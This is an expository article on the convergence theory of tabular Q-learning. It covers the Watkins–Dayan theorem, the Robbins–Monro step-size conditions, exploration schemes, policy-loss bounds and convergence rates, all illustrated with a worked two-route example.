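# Convergence guarantees for Q-learning in fixed and slowly changing worlds, and what they do not promise after sudden change

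## Q-learning and the kind of world it is built for

Q-learning is a method for learning, by trial and error, which action to take in each situation. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program receives rewards for its actions but is never shown the correct ones. The program keeps a table with one number for each pair of situation and action, and after each try it moves one of those numbers a little toward what it has just experienced. If the rules of its world never change, a theorem guarantees that the numbers will converge to the correct values from any starting point, provided the program explores enough and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Real worlds do change, sometimes overnight, and how much of the guarantee still holds then depends on exactly what the theorem assumes and guarantees.

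Q-learning comes from Christopher Watkins's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), which was partly about animals. Behavioural ecologists already used dynamic programming, a way of computing optimal behaviour from a full description of the problem, to work out how an animal should behave. Watkins thought it implausible that animals perform such calculations, and looked for ways they might learn the same behaviour from experience. In *Turing Award 2025*, a short memoir on his web page, he recalls finding the mathematics he needed in a 1962 textbook. In the textbook, the whole structure of the problem was given. He imagined instead a small agent inside the problem that saw one state at a time and knew nothing of the rest. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, later noticed that the thesis's convergence proof did not prove all that it needed to, and he and Watkins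 published a repaired version in 1992.

### States, actions and a fixed world

At each time step the learner is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward (a single number, possibly negative) and moves to a next state. Both the reward and the next state may be random. R(s,a) is the average reward from taking action a in state s, and the transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is then s′. If the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, the process is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. The theory here concerns MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

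*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, treats the condition about history as a restriction on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state has to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Whether a problem counts as changing can therefore depend on what the state includes. Suppose a delivery route is fast in summer and slow in winter. If the state includes the season, this can be one unchanging MDP with some extra states. Otherwise, the learner gets rewards for the same road that shift for no visible reason.

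An MDP is fixed, or stationary, when R and P never change. Its outcomes can still be random. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives the example of a learner that takes action 2 in state 65 twice. The first time it receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15, and the second time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The results differ by chance, while R and P stay the same. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say in a footnote that assuming stationarity "may be disappointing", since coping with changing environments is one of the reasons to build learning systems. They add that many of the algorithms do work in slowly varying environments, though there was very little theory behind this at the time.

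### What the learner is looking for

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Comparing policies requires a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. Q-learning normally uses discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as a trick to keep an infinite sum finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

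The Q-value of a pair (s,a) under some policy is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s now and following the policy from then on. Q* is the same quantity when all the later choices are optimal. It satisfies an equation that refers to itself:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q*(s′,b)

The value of an action under Q* is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that Q* is unique, even though several policies may be optimal. Q* is useful because anyone who has its table can choose the best action by looking up the current state and finding the largest entry, without planning ahead or knowing P or R.

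The smallest useful example has one state and two actions; call it the two-route world. Going left pays 1, going right pays 0.5, both lead straight back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. The best policy is obviously to go left every time, which is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so

- Q*(left) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- Q*(right) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5

Q* for going right is high, even though that route gives half the reward, because it measures the return from going right once and acting optimally afterwards. Going right once lowers the return by only 0.5. A learner that always went right would get a return of 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5.

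### The Bellman operator and why it contracts

Put an arbitrary table Q on the right-hand side of the equation for Q* and a new table comes out on the left. This map from tables to tables is the Bellman operator, written T here:

(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b)

Q* is the table that T leaves unchanged. The convergence theory rests on a further fact, that T brings any two tables closer together. Measure the distance between tables Q₁ and Q₂ by their largest disagreement over all entries, written ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. Then for every pair (s,a)

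|(TQ₁)(s,a) − (TQ₂)(s,a)| = γ |Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) (max_b Q₁(s′,b) − max_b Q₂(s′,b))| ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The rewards cancel because both tables apply to the same world. If no entry of one table differs from its counterpart by more than d, then the tables' largest entries in any state cannot differ by more than d, and averaging over next states cannot increase the difference. Multiplying by γ then shrinks it. *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) gives the full argument and shows that it also covers two smoothed substitutes for the maximum.

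A map with this property is a contraction, here with factor γ. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this property that the fixed point is unique and that many algorithms that apply such operators repeatedly converge rapidly. In the two-route world, start from a table of zeros, whose largest error is 10. One application of T gives 1 for left and 0.5 for right, so both entries are off by 9. The next gives 1.9 and 1.4, both off by 8.1. After 44 applications, the error is below 0.1. The argument holds for any starting table, including one that is correct for a different world, such as yesterday's.

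### The update rule

To apply T one needs R and P, and the learner has neither. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives this as the reason for working from samples. All the learner gets is a single experience: in state s it took action a, received reward r and landed in s′. Q-learning uses it to change one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a))

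The target, r + γ max_b Q(s′,b), is a one-sample estimate of what the Bellman operator would have produced for this entry. The error is the target minus the old entry, and the update removes a fraction α of it, where the step size α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the target replaces the old entry. A small α averages over many experiences, which reduces the effect of chance. The update leaves every other entry unchanged.

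*Convergence proof*, a page of course notes from Tel Aviv University, rearranges the rule to show its link to the operator. The new entry is (1−α) times the old one plus α times (TQ + noise), where the noise averages to zero. So each Q-learning update applies the contraction partially, with noise, and to only one entry.

The maximum in the target is the highest value in the table for any action in the next state, whichever action the learner actually takes there. Q-learning therefore estimates Q* even while the learner behaves erratically, so long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

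### Three updates by hand, and the need to explore

In the two-route world, the table starts with all zeros and α = 0.5. The entries tie, so the learner picks arbitrarily. If it goes right, the reward is 0.5. The best entry in the table is still 0, so the target is also 0.5, and the entry for right moves halfway there, to 0.25.

Suppose the learner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the largest entry. Its entry for right is 0.25 and its entry for left is 0, so it goes right again and keeps going right forever. The entry for right climbs toward 5, the true value of always going right, but the entry for left stays at 0 because the learner never tries left. Its arbitrary first choice therefore leaves it with half the reward it could have had.

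Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn about them. The simplest scheme is the ε-greedy rule: with probability 1−ε take the action with the largest entry, and with probability ε pick one at random from all the actions, each equally likely. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes the worse-looking one on 5% of steps. Sooner or later it goes left. Suppose it does so on the next step, and then again:

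| Update | Action | Target | Q(left) after | Q(right) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | left | 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.225 | 0.6125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | left | 1 + 0.9 × 0.6125 ≈ 1.551 | ≈ 1.082 | 0.25 |

After the second update, left has the larger entry, and the greedy choice is correct from then on. The values are still far too low, though. Each further update to left removes only 5% of its remaining distance from 10, because the target depends on the same underestimate that the update is meant to correct.

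The greedy trap also occurs in other problems. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy learner on 2,000 randomly generated problems with one state, ten actions and noisy rewards. It found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of that action were disappointing and it never tried it again. Learners with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action, but never chose it more than 91% of the time, because they kept making random picks even when there was nothing left to learn. Large worlds make the problem worse. Watkins's memoir shows a half-trained ε-greedy learner on a grid of 500 by 500 cells. He remarks that reinforcement learning supplies only half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration.

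### Arriving, arriving soon, and the cost of the trip

A convergence theorem settles whether learning ends at the right answer. Kaelbling and colleagues call such guarantees "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". This is blunt, but their reasoning is good. A learner that quickly reaches 99% of the best possible performance and stays there may be worth more than one that is certain to reach 100% but takes a very long time.

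How fast Q-learning converges is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether convergence means a correct policy or accurate values. In the worked example, the policy was right after two updates, but the entry for left was only 1.08 after the third and needs another 88 updates to that entry to come within 0.1 of 10. Two methods can also converge to the same result at very different speeds. On a grid of 3,277 states in Kaelbling and colleagues' survey, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to converge. Dyna, which also builds a model of the world and uses it to make extra updates between steps, needed 62,000.

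The reward a learner loses while learning is usually measured as regret, the expected shortfall compared with behaving optimally from the start. A fast learner can still have high regret if its mistakes lose a lot of reward, and learning the correct values does not by itself stop the losses. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid that has a cliff along one edge, where each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Q-learning correctly learned that the shortest path runs along the edge, but with ε = 0.1 it kept falling off. It earned less per episode than Sarsa, a related method whose targets take the random steps into account. Sarsa therefore learned a longer path further from the cliff.

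The two-route world has a mild version of the same loss. A learner with a perfect table and ε = 0.1 still goes right on an average of one step in twenty, so it loses an average of 0.025 reward per step for as long as it runs. Lowering ε toward zero removes this loss, but the learner then hardly ever tries the right-hand route again, which is harmless only if that route's reward never rises above 1.

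## What the convergence theorem says for a fixed world

In a fixed world, the right-hand route never gets better. For such worlds, the 1992 theorem of Watkins and Dayan gives an exact guarantee that Q-learning converges. The theorem requires a few conditions, including that the world stays fixed.

### The theorem

The world has finitely many states and actions, the discount factor γ is below 1, and no reward exceeds some bound B in size. The learner keeps its estimates in a table and applies the update rule. Write α_i(s,a) for the step size it uses the i-th time it updates the pair (s,a). Every step size lies between 0 and 1, and for every pair

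Σ_i α_i(s,a) = ∞ and Σ_i α_i(s,a)² < ∞

Then every entry of the table converges to its correct value Q*(s,a) with probability 1.

These two requirements on the step sizes are called the Robbins–Monro conditions, after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, whose 1951 method they come from. The step size 1/i meets both, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is about 1.64. The first condition also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, since a sum of finitely many step sizes cannot be infinite. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition in the theorem. They concede that it is strong, but argue that in a random world no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy under a weaker one.

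"With probability 1" allows for freak runs, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever, whose total probability is zero.

The theorem is less strict about where the experiences come from. They need not be consecutive, so one may end in state 12 and the next begin in state 40. A learner can therefore use a simulator that it resets at will, as well as a single uninterrupted run.

### The proof as a card game

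Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an invented world, the action-replay process, which they describe as a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size of one experience. The cards are stacked in order with the newest on top, and a card holding the initial table sits beneath the oldest. A position in the game is a pair (s,n), where s is a state of the real world and the deck holds the first n experiences.

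To play action a from (s,n), the player discards cards from the top of the deck until one matches both s and a. The player then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state on the card, and continues with only the cards beneath it. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. If the search reaches the bottom card, the game ends, and the final reward is the initial table's value for (s,a).

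The best value a player can get from (s,n) after opening with action a exactly equals the learner's table entry for (s,a) after n updates. The three updates worked by hand in the two-route world make a deck of three cards (right, left, left), each with step size 0.5, on top of a bottom card of zeros. If the player opens with left, the top card lands heads half the time, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves two cards. The best possible value from there is 0.6125, so this branch is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.6125 ≈ 1.551. The other half of the time the card lands tails, and the player is going left with two cards, which is worth 0.6125. The average is 1.082, the table's entry for left after the third update. The general proof applies the same sum by induction. The heads and tails branches, weighted by α and 1−α, give the two terms of the update rule.

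So the learner's table is always the exact solution of the game. The rest of the proof shows in four steps that the game approaches the real world as the deck grows.

1. Only the first k actions matter much. Everything after them is worth at most γ^k B/(1−γ), which discounting makes as small as one likes.
2. From a tall enough deck, k actions almost never dig down to the old cards. The chance that one action passes over every matching card above a given level is the product of their factors (1−α). That is at most exp(−Σα), which goes to zero because the step sizes sum to infinity.
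3. The game's average rewards and transition probabilities converge to R and P. Each new card for (s,a) changes the game's mean reward for that pair from X to (1−α)X + αr. This is a running average of the observed rewards, and under the Robbins–Monro conditions it converges to the true mean. The same goes for the share of replays that lead to each next state.
4. Two worlds with nearly equal rewards and transitions give nearly equal values over k actions. The gap grows at most with the square of k.

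For any chosen margin, the proof first fixes k, then a level of the deck above which the game is accurate enough, then a height from which k actions stay above that level. From that height on, the game's values, which are the entries in the learner's table, are within the margin of Q*.

### Where the proof needs old and new samples to agree

Step 3 relies on the world being fixed, because the result about running averages applies to samples that all have the same mean. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives a modern version of the card proof and explicitly assumes that the next state always follows the same law P(s′|s,a), whatever has happened before. The paper's statement of the averaging result requires only a common mean, which is slightly too weak. If a single coin toss decided whether all rewards would be 0 or all would be 1, each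 reward would have mean 0.5, but the average would not converge to 0.5. The assumption about P rules out such cases because it holds whatever has happened before.

Suppose the right-hand route gives a reward of 0.5 on each of its first 1,000 tries and 2 on each of the next 1,000. With step size 1/i, all 2,000 cards for that route are equally likely to come up, so its mean reward in the game is 1.25, which the route has never given. The table is still the exact solution of the game, but the game now blends two worlds and matches neither. The delivery driver whose state omits the season likewise mixes summer cards with winter ones.

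The blend is temporary if the world has settled. Regehr and Ayoub show that the chance of replaying any card older than a given moment is at most exp(−Σα), where the sum runs over the pair's step sizes since that moment, so the old cards fade out. If the world keeps changing, the average has no fixed value to converge to, and the proof no longer holds.

### Contraction plus averaged noise

Two groups working separately soon produced a different kind of proof. It treats Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the theory of solving an equation x = F(x) when every evaluation of F is noisy. The existing theory did not quite fit because it measured progress by smooth distances, such as straight-line distance. The Bellman operator is guaranteed to bring two tables closer only when the distance between them is defined as the largest difference between matching entries.

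Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, extended the theory to that distance. Subtract Q* from both sides of the update rule and write Δ for the error Q − Q*. For the pair that the learner updates,

Δ(s,a) ← (1−α) Δ(s,a) + α F, where F = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q*(s,a)

Given the past, the average of F is at most γ‖Δ‖ in size, because of the contraction. Its variance is at most a constant times (1 + ‖Δ‖)², so it stays bounded as long as the error does. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that any process with these two properties and Robbins–Monro step sizes converges to zero. The convergence of Q-learning then follows in a few lines.

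*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gives a version of the proof in which the mechanism is easier to see. It first shows that the table's entries stay bounded, so every error is at most some D. It then splits each entry's error into a part that follows the average target and a part that collects the noise. The average target is always within γD of the correct value, and the first part converges to within that distance because the step sizes sum to infinity. The noise part is a running average of terms with mean zero, and it shrinks to zero because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Eventually every error is at most γ(1+2δ)D, where δ is a margin small enough to keep γ(1+2δ) below 1. The argument then repeats from this smaller bound.

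With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, each round multiplies the bound by 0.918. Reducing the error from 10 to below 0.1 takes 54 rounds, compared with 44 applications of the exact Bellman operator. However, the proof doesn't limit how many updates a round can take.

Tsitsiklis's proof also covers more learners. It allows unbounded rewards as long as their variance is finite. More importantly, it allows the learner to choose actions based on what it has learned, provided it makes each choice before seeing the random outcome. Tsitsiklis points out that the 1992 proof implicitly assumes that the step sizes for each state-action pair, and therefore the schedule of visits, are fixed in advance. Strictly, that excludes an ε-greedy learner, which uses its current Q-values to choose actions.

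### What goes wrong without each condition

A learner that doesn't keep trying every action in every state can settle on a poor action because it never learns that another is better. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, confirm that purely greedy learning does not in general converge to optimal solutions. It can still work well without that guarantee, and they note that it had produced the world's best backgammon program and state-of-the-art elevator controllers.

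If the step sizes shrink too fast, the estimates can stall before they reach the correct values. Suppose the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite. The product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… is 1/2, so at least half the weight of each entry stays on its initial value however long learning continues. In the two-route world, let every entry start at zero, and let M be the highest value that any entry reaches or approaches. Then M is at most half of 1 + 0.9M, which gives M ≤ 0.91, while the correct values are 10 and 9.5.

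If the step sizes don't shrink, the noise never averages out. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an action's reward is 0 or 1, with γ = 0 and α = 0.1. The correct value is 0.5, and the estimate keeps fluctuating around it with a standard deviation of about 0.11. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) prove more generally that with a constant step size, the influence of the initial table decays geometrically, but a lasting error remains, with a bound that depends on the step size. The condition on the squares is needed only because of noise. The two-route world has no noise, so a learner there with α = 0.5 on every update still converges, as long as it keeps trying both routes.

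The conditions on rewards and discounting keep Q* finite. A lottery that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite mean, so an action that plays it has no finite Q* to converge to. With γ = 1, going left forever in the two-route world has infinite value, and once left has the larger entry, every update adds α to that entry. Watkins and Dayan still allow γ = 1 if the world always reaches a goal state eventually, whatever the learner does. Tsitsiklis extends this to route-finding problems in which a bad policy could circle forever, provided that circling always gives a negative reward on average and the table stays bounded.

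The theorem also assumes that Q-values are stored in a table. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, which matters when a neural network is used instead of a table.

### States the learner cannot get back to

A learner can explore as much as possible and still fail to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, because some worlds make that impossible. Nanda and Chen give a very simple counterexample in which each state has one action, every reward is exactly 1, and γ = 0. The correct value is therefore 1 everywhere, with no noise to average out and no policy to find.

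Suppose that at least one state cannot be reached from some other. Then there is a group of states that the learner can never leave once it is inside. If it starts inside and the initial entries for the states outside are 0, it never updates those entries, so the largest error in the table is always at least 1, whatever the step sizes.

Nanda and Chen use this to defend the only assumption their theorems make about the world, that under some policy the learner can get from every state to every other. They call this assumption necessary even for eventual convergence. That is right for a learner that has one continuous run and must learn every entry in the table, whatever the initial values. But it is too strong for a learner that can restart in any state, as it can in a simulator, because Watkins and Dayan don't require each experience to start where the last one ended.

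The wrong entries may also do no harm, because they belong to states that the learner will never see again. The closed group is a complete world of its own, so if the learner keeps trying every action in every state there, the theorem applies and the values for those states converge. The wrong entries cause trouble only if the way out later opens or someone moves the robot to the other side of the door.

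### Three things "regardless of the start" could mean

The common claim that Q-learning converges regardless of where it starts could refer to the initial table, the first state or the learner's early behaviour, and the theorem treats them differently.

The initial table does not affect the limit, and this is the strongest of the three senses. Watkins and Dayan allow any values on the bottom card, and the weight on that card fades to zero. (Regehr and Ayoub start from a table of zeros, but only for convenience.) If a world changes once, however drastically, and then stays fixed, the table at the moment of the change serves as an initial table for the new world. The step sizes still sum to infinity after finitely many are removed, so the remaining ones meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the theorem applies from then on, and the table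 converges to the new Q*.

The first state doesn't affect which entries become correct if the learner can get from any state to any other and keeps exploring. Singh and colleagues assume such a world, which they call communicating. If the learner can't return to some states after leaving them, the first state can determine which entries ever become correct, as in Nanda and Chen's example.

Early behaviour is the trickiest of the three. A learner can act absurdly for its first million steps without affecting the limit, provided that it still visits every state-action pair infinitely often afterwards. Two kinds of early mistake prevent those visits. The learner can move somewhere that leaves it unable to return to earlier states, or it can settle into a habit that ends exploration, as the greedy learner does after its first move.

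### Correct values and correct behaviour

The theorem guarantees only that the values in the table converge. In a communicating world, a learner that picks every action at random forever satisfies all the theorem's conditions. Its table converges to Q*, but its behaviour never improves. For its behaviour to become optimal too, exploration has to fade, but slowly enough that it never effectively ends.

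Singh and colleagues show that a Q-learning learner's table and policy both converge to optimal ones if the learner is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE). A GLIE learner tries each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it chooses greedily with probability 1.

Their simplest example is an ε-greedy learner with ε = c/n, where n counts its visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. As n grows, ε goes to zero, but the chances of picking a given action at random still sum to infinity because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. An extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, then implies that the learner takes the action infinitely often. With ε = c/n², the sum would be finite, and the learner could permanently stop taking an action.

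An action can be tried infinitely often and still be tried very rarely. In the two-route world with c = 0.9, if left always looks better, the learner goes right with probability 0.45/n on its n-th visit. Over the first million visits, it goes right between six and seven times on average. With 0.9/n² in place of 0.9/n, it goes right less than once on average over an endless run.

Boltzmann exploration is a subtler scheme that takes into account how low an action's Q-value is. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), so a larger β makes the learner greedier. Singh and colleagues set β to ln n divided by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values for the state. With m actions, this gives even the action with the lowest Q-value a chance of at least 1/(mn) on the n-th visit, which is again just enough to ensure that every action is tried infinitely often.

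Singh and colleagues note that as exploration fades, the learner becomes less able to adapt. A learner that explores at a constant rate keeps that ability, but its behaviour never becomes fully optimal. But constant exploration helps little if the step sizes still shrink to zero, though in a fixed world the only harm is wasted effort. As Singh and colleagues remark of a related method, such a learner goes on exploring in the limit but can no longer learn from what it finds.

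Exploring forever can also change which action is best, as it did on the path along the cliff. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, with γ = 0.9, the riskier of two actions is worth 75.8 and the safer one 74.9 if the learner doesn't explore later. If it explores on half its steps, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the safer action becomes slightly better.

### What an error in the table costs

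No table is ever exactly right after finitely many updates, so it matters how much a remaining error can cost. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier result of Dimitri Bertsekas which shows that small errors cannot make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad, and extended it to Q-learning. Nanda and Chen prove a convenient form of the bound. Let π be the greedy policy for a table Q, and Q^π the values that result from following π. Then

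‖Q^π − Q*‖ ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)) ‖Q − Q*‖

The proof is short. Write d for ‖Q − Q*‖, T for the Bellman operator and T^π for its counterpart that follows π instead of taking the maximum. Since π is greedy for Q, TQ and T^πQ are the same table, so

Q* − Q^π = (TQ* − TQ) + (T^πQ − T^πQ^π)

The contraction limits the first bracket to γd. In the second, Q exceeds Q* by at most d, so replacing Q with Q* adds at most another γd, and the remaining term is at most γ‖Q* − Q^π‖. Adding these limits yields ‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2γd + γ‖Q* − Q^π‖, and rearranging gives the bound.

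The factor is 18 when γ = 0.9 and 198 when γ = 0.99. Its size is not an artefact of the proof, because the two-route world reaches the bound exactly. Suppose both entries are 9.75, an error of 0.25 in each, and the learner breaks the tie by going right. It then goes right forever. The true values of this policy are 5.5 for left and 5 for right, each 4.5 below the correct value, and 18 × 0.25 = 4.5. The loss from following the policy is a little larger, 5 instead of 4.5, because Q^π leaves the first action free and so omits the loss from the policy's own first choice. Including that loss raises the factor to 2/(1−γ), which is 20 here.

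For most tables the bound is much larger than the actual loss. Any table in the two-route world with errors below 0.25 gives the optimal policy, so its loss is zero. After the three updates done by hand, the policy was already optimal, but the largest error was 9.25, for which the bound allows a loss of 166. Errors cause a loss only if they change the ranking of actions, so an error that all the entries share is harmless.

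A set of lecture notes, *Upper bounds on policy loss*, gives the same factor for a planner that stores one value per state and uses a known model to look one step ahead, and says the bound is probably loose. It is certainly loose in the two-route world, because both routes lead back to the same state, so an error in that state's value cannot change the choice between them.

Also, the bound covers only the greedy policy, which an exploring learner doesn't follow exactly. For a learner that mixes random picks with a smoothed version of the greedy choice, and rewards no larger than 1, Nanda and Chen add a term 2ε/(1−γ)² for the random picks and another for the smoothing. Neither term shrinks as the table improves. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the term for random picks is 20, which is no constraint because the values of two policies can't differ by more than that. The actual loss in the two-route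 world, with a perfect table and plain ε-greedy choice, is 0.225.

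## How fast Q-learning converges in a fixed world

The convergence theorem guarantees that the table's error eventually stays within any given positive margin, but it doesn't limit how long this takes. Suppose a learner uses a step size of zero for its first trillion updates of each pair, then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These step sizes still satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, so the theorem applies, yet the learner learns nothing from those first trillion updates. A convergence rate therefore has to be derived from the particular step sizes and how often the learner visits each pair.

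### One state and one action

The simplest world has one state, one action and a fixed reward r. The correct value is r/(1−γ). Write e for the table's single entry minus that value. The target r + γQ differs from the correct value by γe, so an update replaces e with (1−α)e + αγe:

e ← (1 − α(1−γ)) e

The factor 1−γ appears because the learner builds most of each target from its own old estimate. With γ = 0.9, even a step size of 1 removes only 10% of the error.

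Now let α = 1/n on the n-th visit. After N visits the starting error has been multiplied by

(1 − (1−γ)/1)(1 − (1−γ)/2) … (1 − (1−γ)/N)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N grows like the logarithm of N, so this product falls roughly like N^−(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 it is about 0.94 × N^−0.1. Halving the error takes about 530 visits, and each further halving multiplies the number of visits by 2^10, or 1,024. A tenfold reduction takes about 5.1 billion visits. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes nearly 10^100. Convergence is this slow even though the learner satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions, faces no noise and has nothing to explore.

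A constant step size does far better here, because the error after N visits is (1 − α(1−γ))^N times the starting error, which is a geometric decline. The drawback is that noise never averages out. For the earlier coin-toss reward of 0 or 1, whose variance σ² is 1/4, the error's variance v settles where the shrinking of old error balances the fresh noise:

v = (1 − α(1−γ))² v + α²σ², which gives v ≈ ασ²/(2(1−γ)) for small α

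This lasting error is the noise floor. With γ = 0.9 the figures are as follows.

| Constant α | Visits to cut the starting error tenfold | Standard deviation of the lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | about 2,300 | 0.11 |

Since the variance is proportional to α, the typical error is proportional to √α. Dividing α by ten makes the learner ten times slower to forget its starting table, but lowers the floor only about threefold. (A learner whose target moves faces the same trade-off, with more at stake.)

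### Step sizes that shrink more slowly

*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves an upper bound on convergence time that grows exponentially in 1/(1−γ) for the linear step size 1/n, and gives a simple example in which this exponential growth occurs. For polynomial step sizes 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only as a power of 1/(1−γ).

*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compares earlier results and lists the linear bound with a factor of 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 1,024 for γ = 0.9. The one-state world shows that this understates the number of steps needed for high accuracy, because each halving of the error multiplies the required steps by that factor again.

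The polynomial bound shows what the choice of ω trades off. Write ξ for the largest error allowed in any entry. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of updates needed for each pair is

(1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−ω))

The first term is the time needed to average out noise, and the second is the time for the starting table's influence to fade. When ω is close to 1, the first term is shorter but the second becomes very large. With ω = 4/5, both terms contain the fifth power of 1/(1−γ), and any other ω raises that power in one of them. However, the first term then grows like 1/ξ^2.5, while plain averaging of independent samples needs only 1/ξ².

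A neater remedy is to keep the linear shape but use a step size that decays more slowly, at a rate set by γ: α = 1/(1 + (1−γ)n). In the one-state world, the product of the shrinking factors over N visits is then 1/(1 + (1−γ)N), so reducing the error tenfold with γ = 0.9 takes exactly 90 visits.

| Step size on the n-th visit | Share of the starting error left after N visits (γ = 0.9) | Visits for a tenfold reduction | Does noise average out? |
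|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | about 0.94 × N^−0.1 | 5.1 billion | yes |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 1.54 × exp(−0.5 N^0.2) | about 4,900 | yes |
| 1/(1 + 0.1n) | 1/(1 + 0.1N) | 90 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.99^N | 230 | no |

The first three rows all satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, so the convergence theorem does not distinguish between them.

Qu and Wierman (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, extended the rescaled step to a learner that has one continuous run and updates one entry at a time. Their step size is h/(t + t₀), where t counts all the learner's steps and not just the visits to one pair. A pair that the learner rarely visits would miss most of the large early steps, so h has to make up for this:

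h ≥ 4/(μ_min(1−γ))

Here μ_min is the long-run share of steps that go to the least visited pair. The offset t₀ must be at least 4h and at least a multiple of the mixing time, which is roughly the time until the learner's position no longer depends on where it started. With these choices, the number of steps needed grows polynomially, like 1/((1−γ)⁵ξ²), rather than exponentially.

Qu and Wierman state all their constants, so the guarantee can be calculated for a given world. One example is the two-route world with γ = 0.9, h = 80, t₀ = 320, and a learner that picks its route at random, so that μ_min = 0.5. The formula gives about 2 trillion steps to be 95% sure that every entry is within 1 of its correct value. The same learner with the same step sizes reaches that accuracy in about 250 steps. The comparison is a little unfair because the theorem has to cover noisy worlds and this one has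 no noise. But the gap is ten orders of magnitude, so the bound should be used only to see how the time scales with γ and ξ, not to estimate the time itself.

### The sharpest known bound

Li and colleagues settled how the time scales with γ for a learner that has a simulator and updates every pair once per round from fresh samples. With a suitable constant or rescaled step size, about 1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²) rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that fewer rounds are not generally enough, because in a world with four states, Q-learning that starts from zeros needs about that many with any constant or rescaled linear step size.

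The hard part of that world is a state with two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually leads back to the same state, but sometimes moves the learner to a state with no further reward. The correct values of the two actions are equal, but their estimates are noisy, and Q-learning's target uses the larger one. Suppose each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The larger of the two is too high three times out of four, so on average it is 0.5 too high, even though neither estimate is biased. This overestimate enters the next target for both actions, so the error compounds. Very small step sizes avoid this, but the values in the starting table then take a long time to fade.

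Any method needs at least on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ξ²) such samples for each pair. Learners that first estimate R and P and then plan with them achieve this order, as does a version of Q-learning that reduces the noise in its targets. Plain Q-learning needs about 1/(1−γ) times as many samples, a factor of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* still presents Li and colleagues' result as the state of the art for this setting, and notes that the gap disappears when there is only one action and hence no maximum to take.

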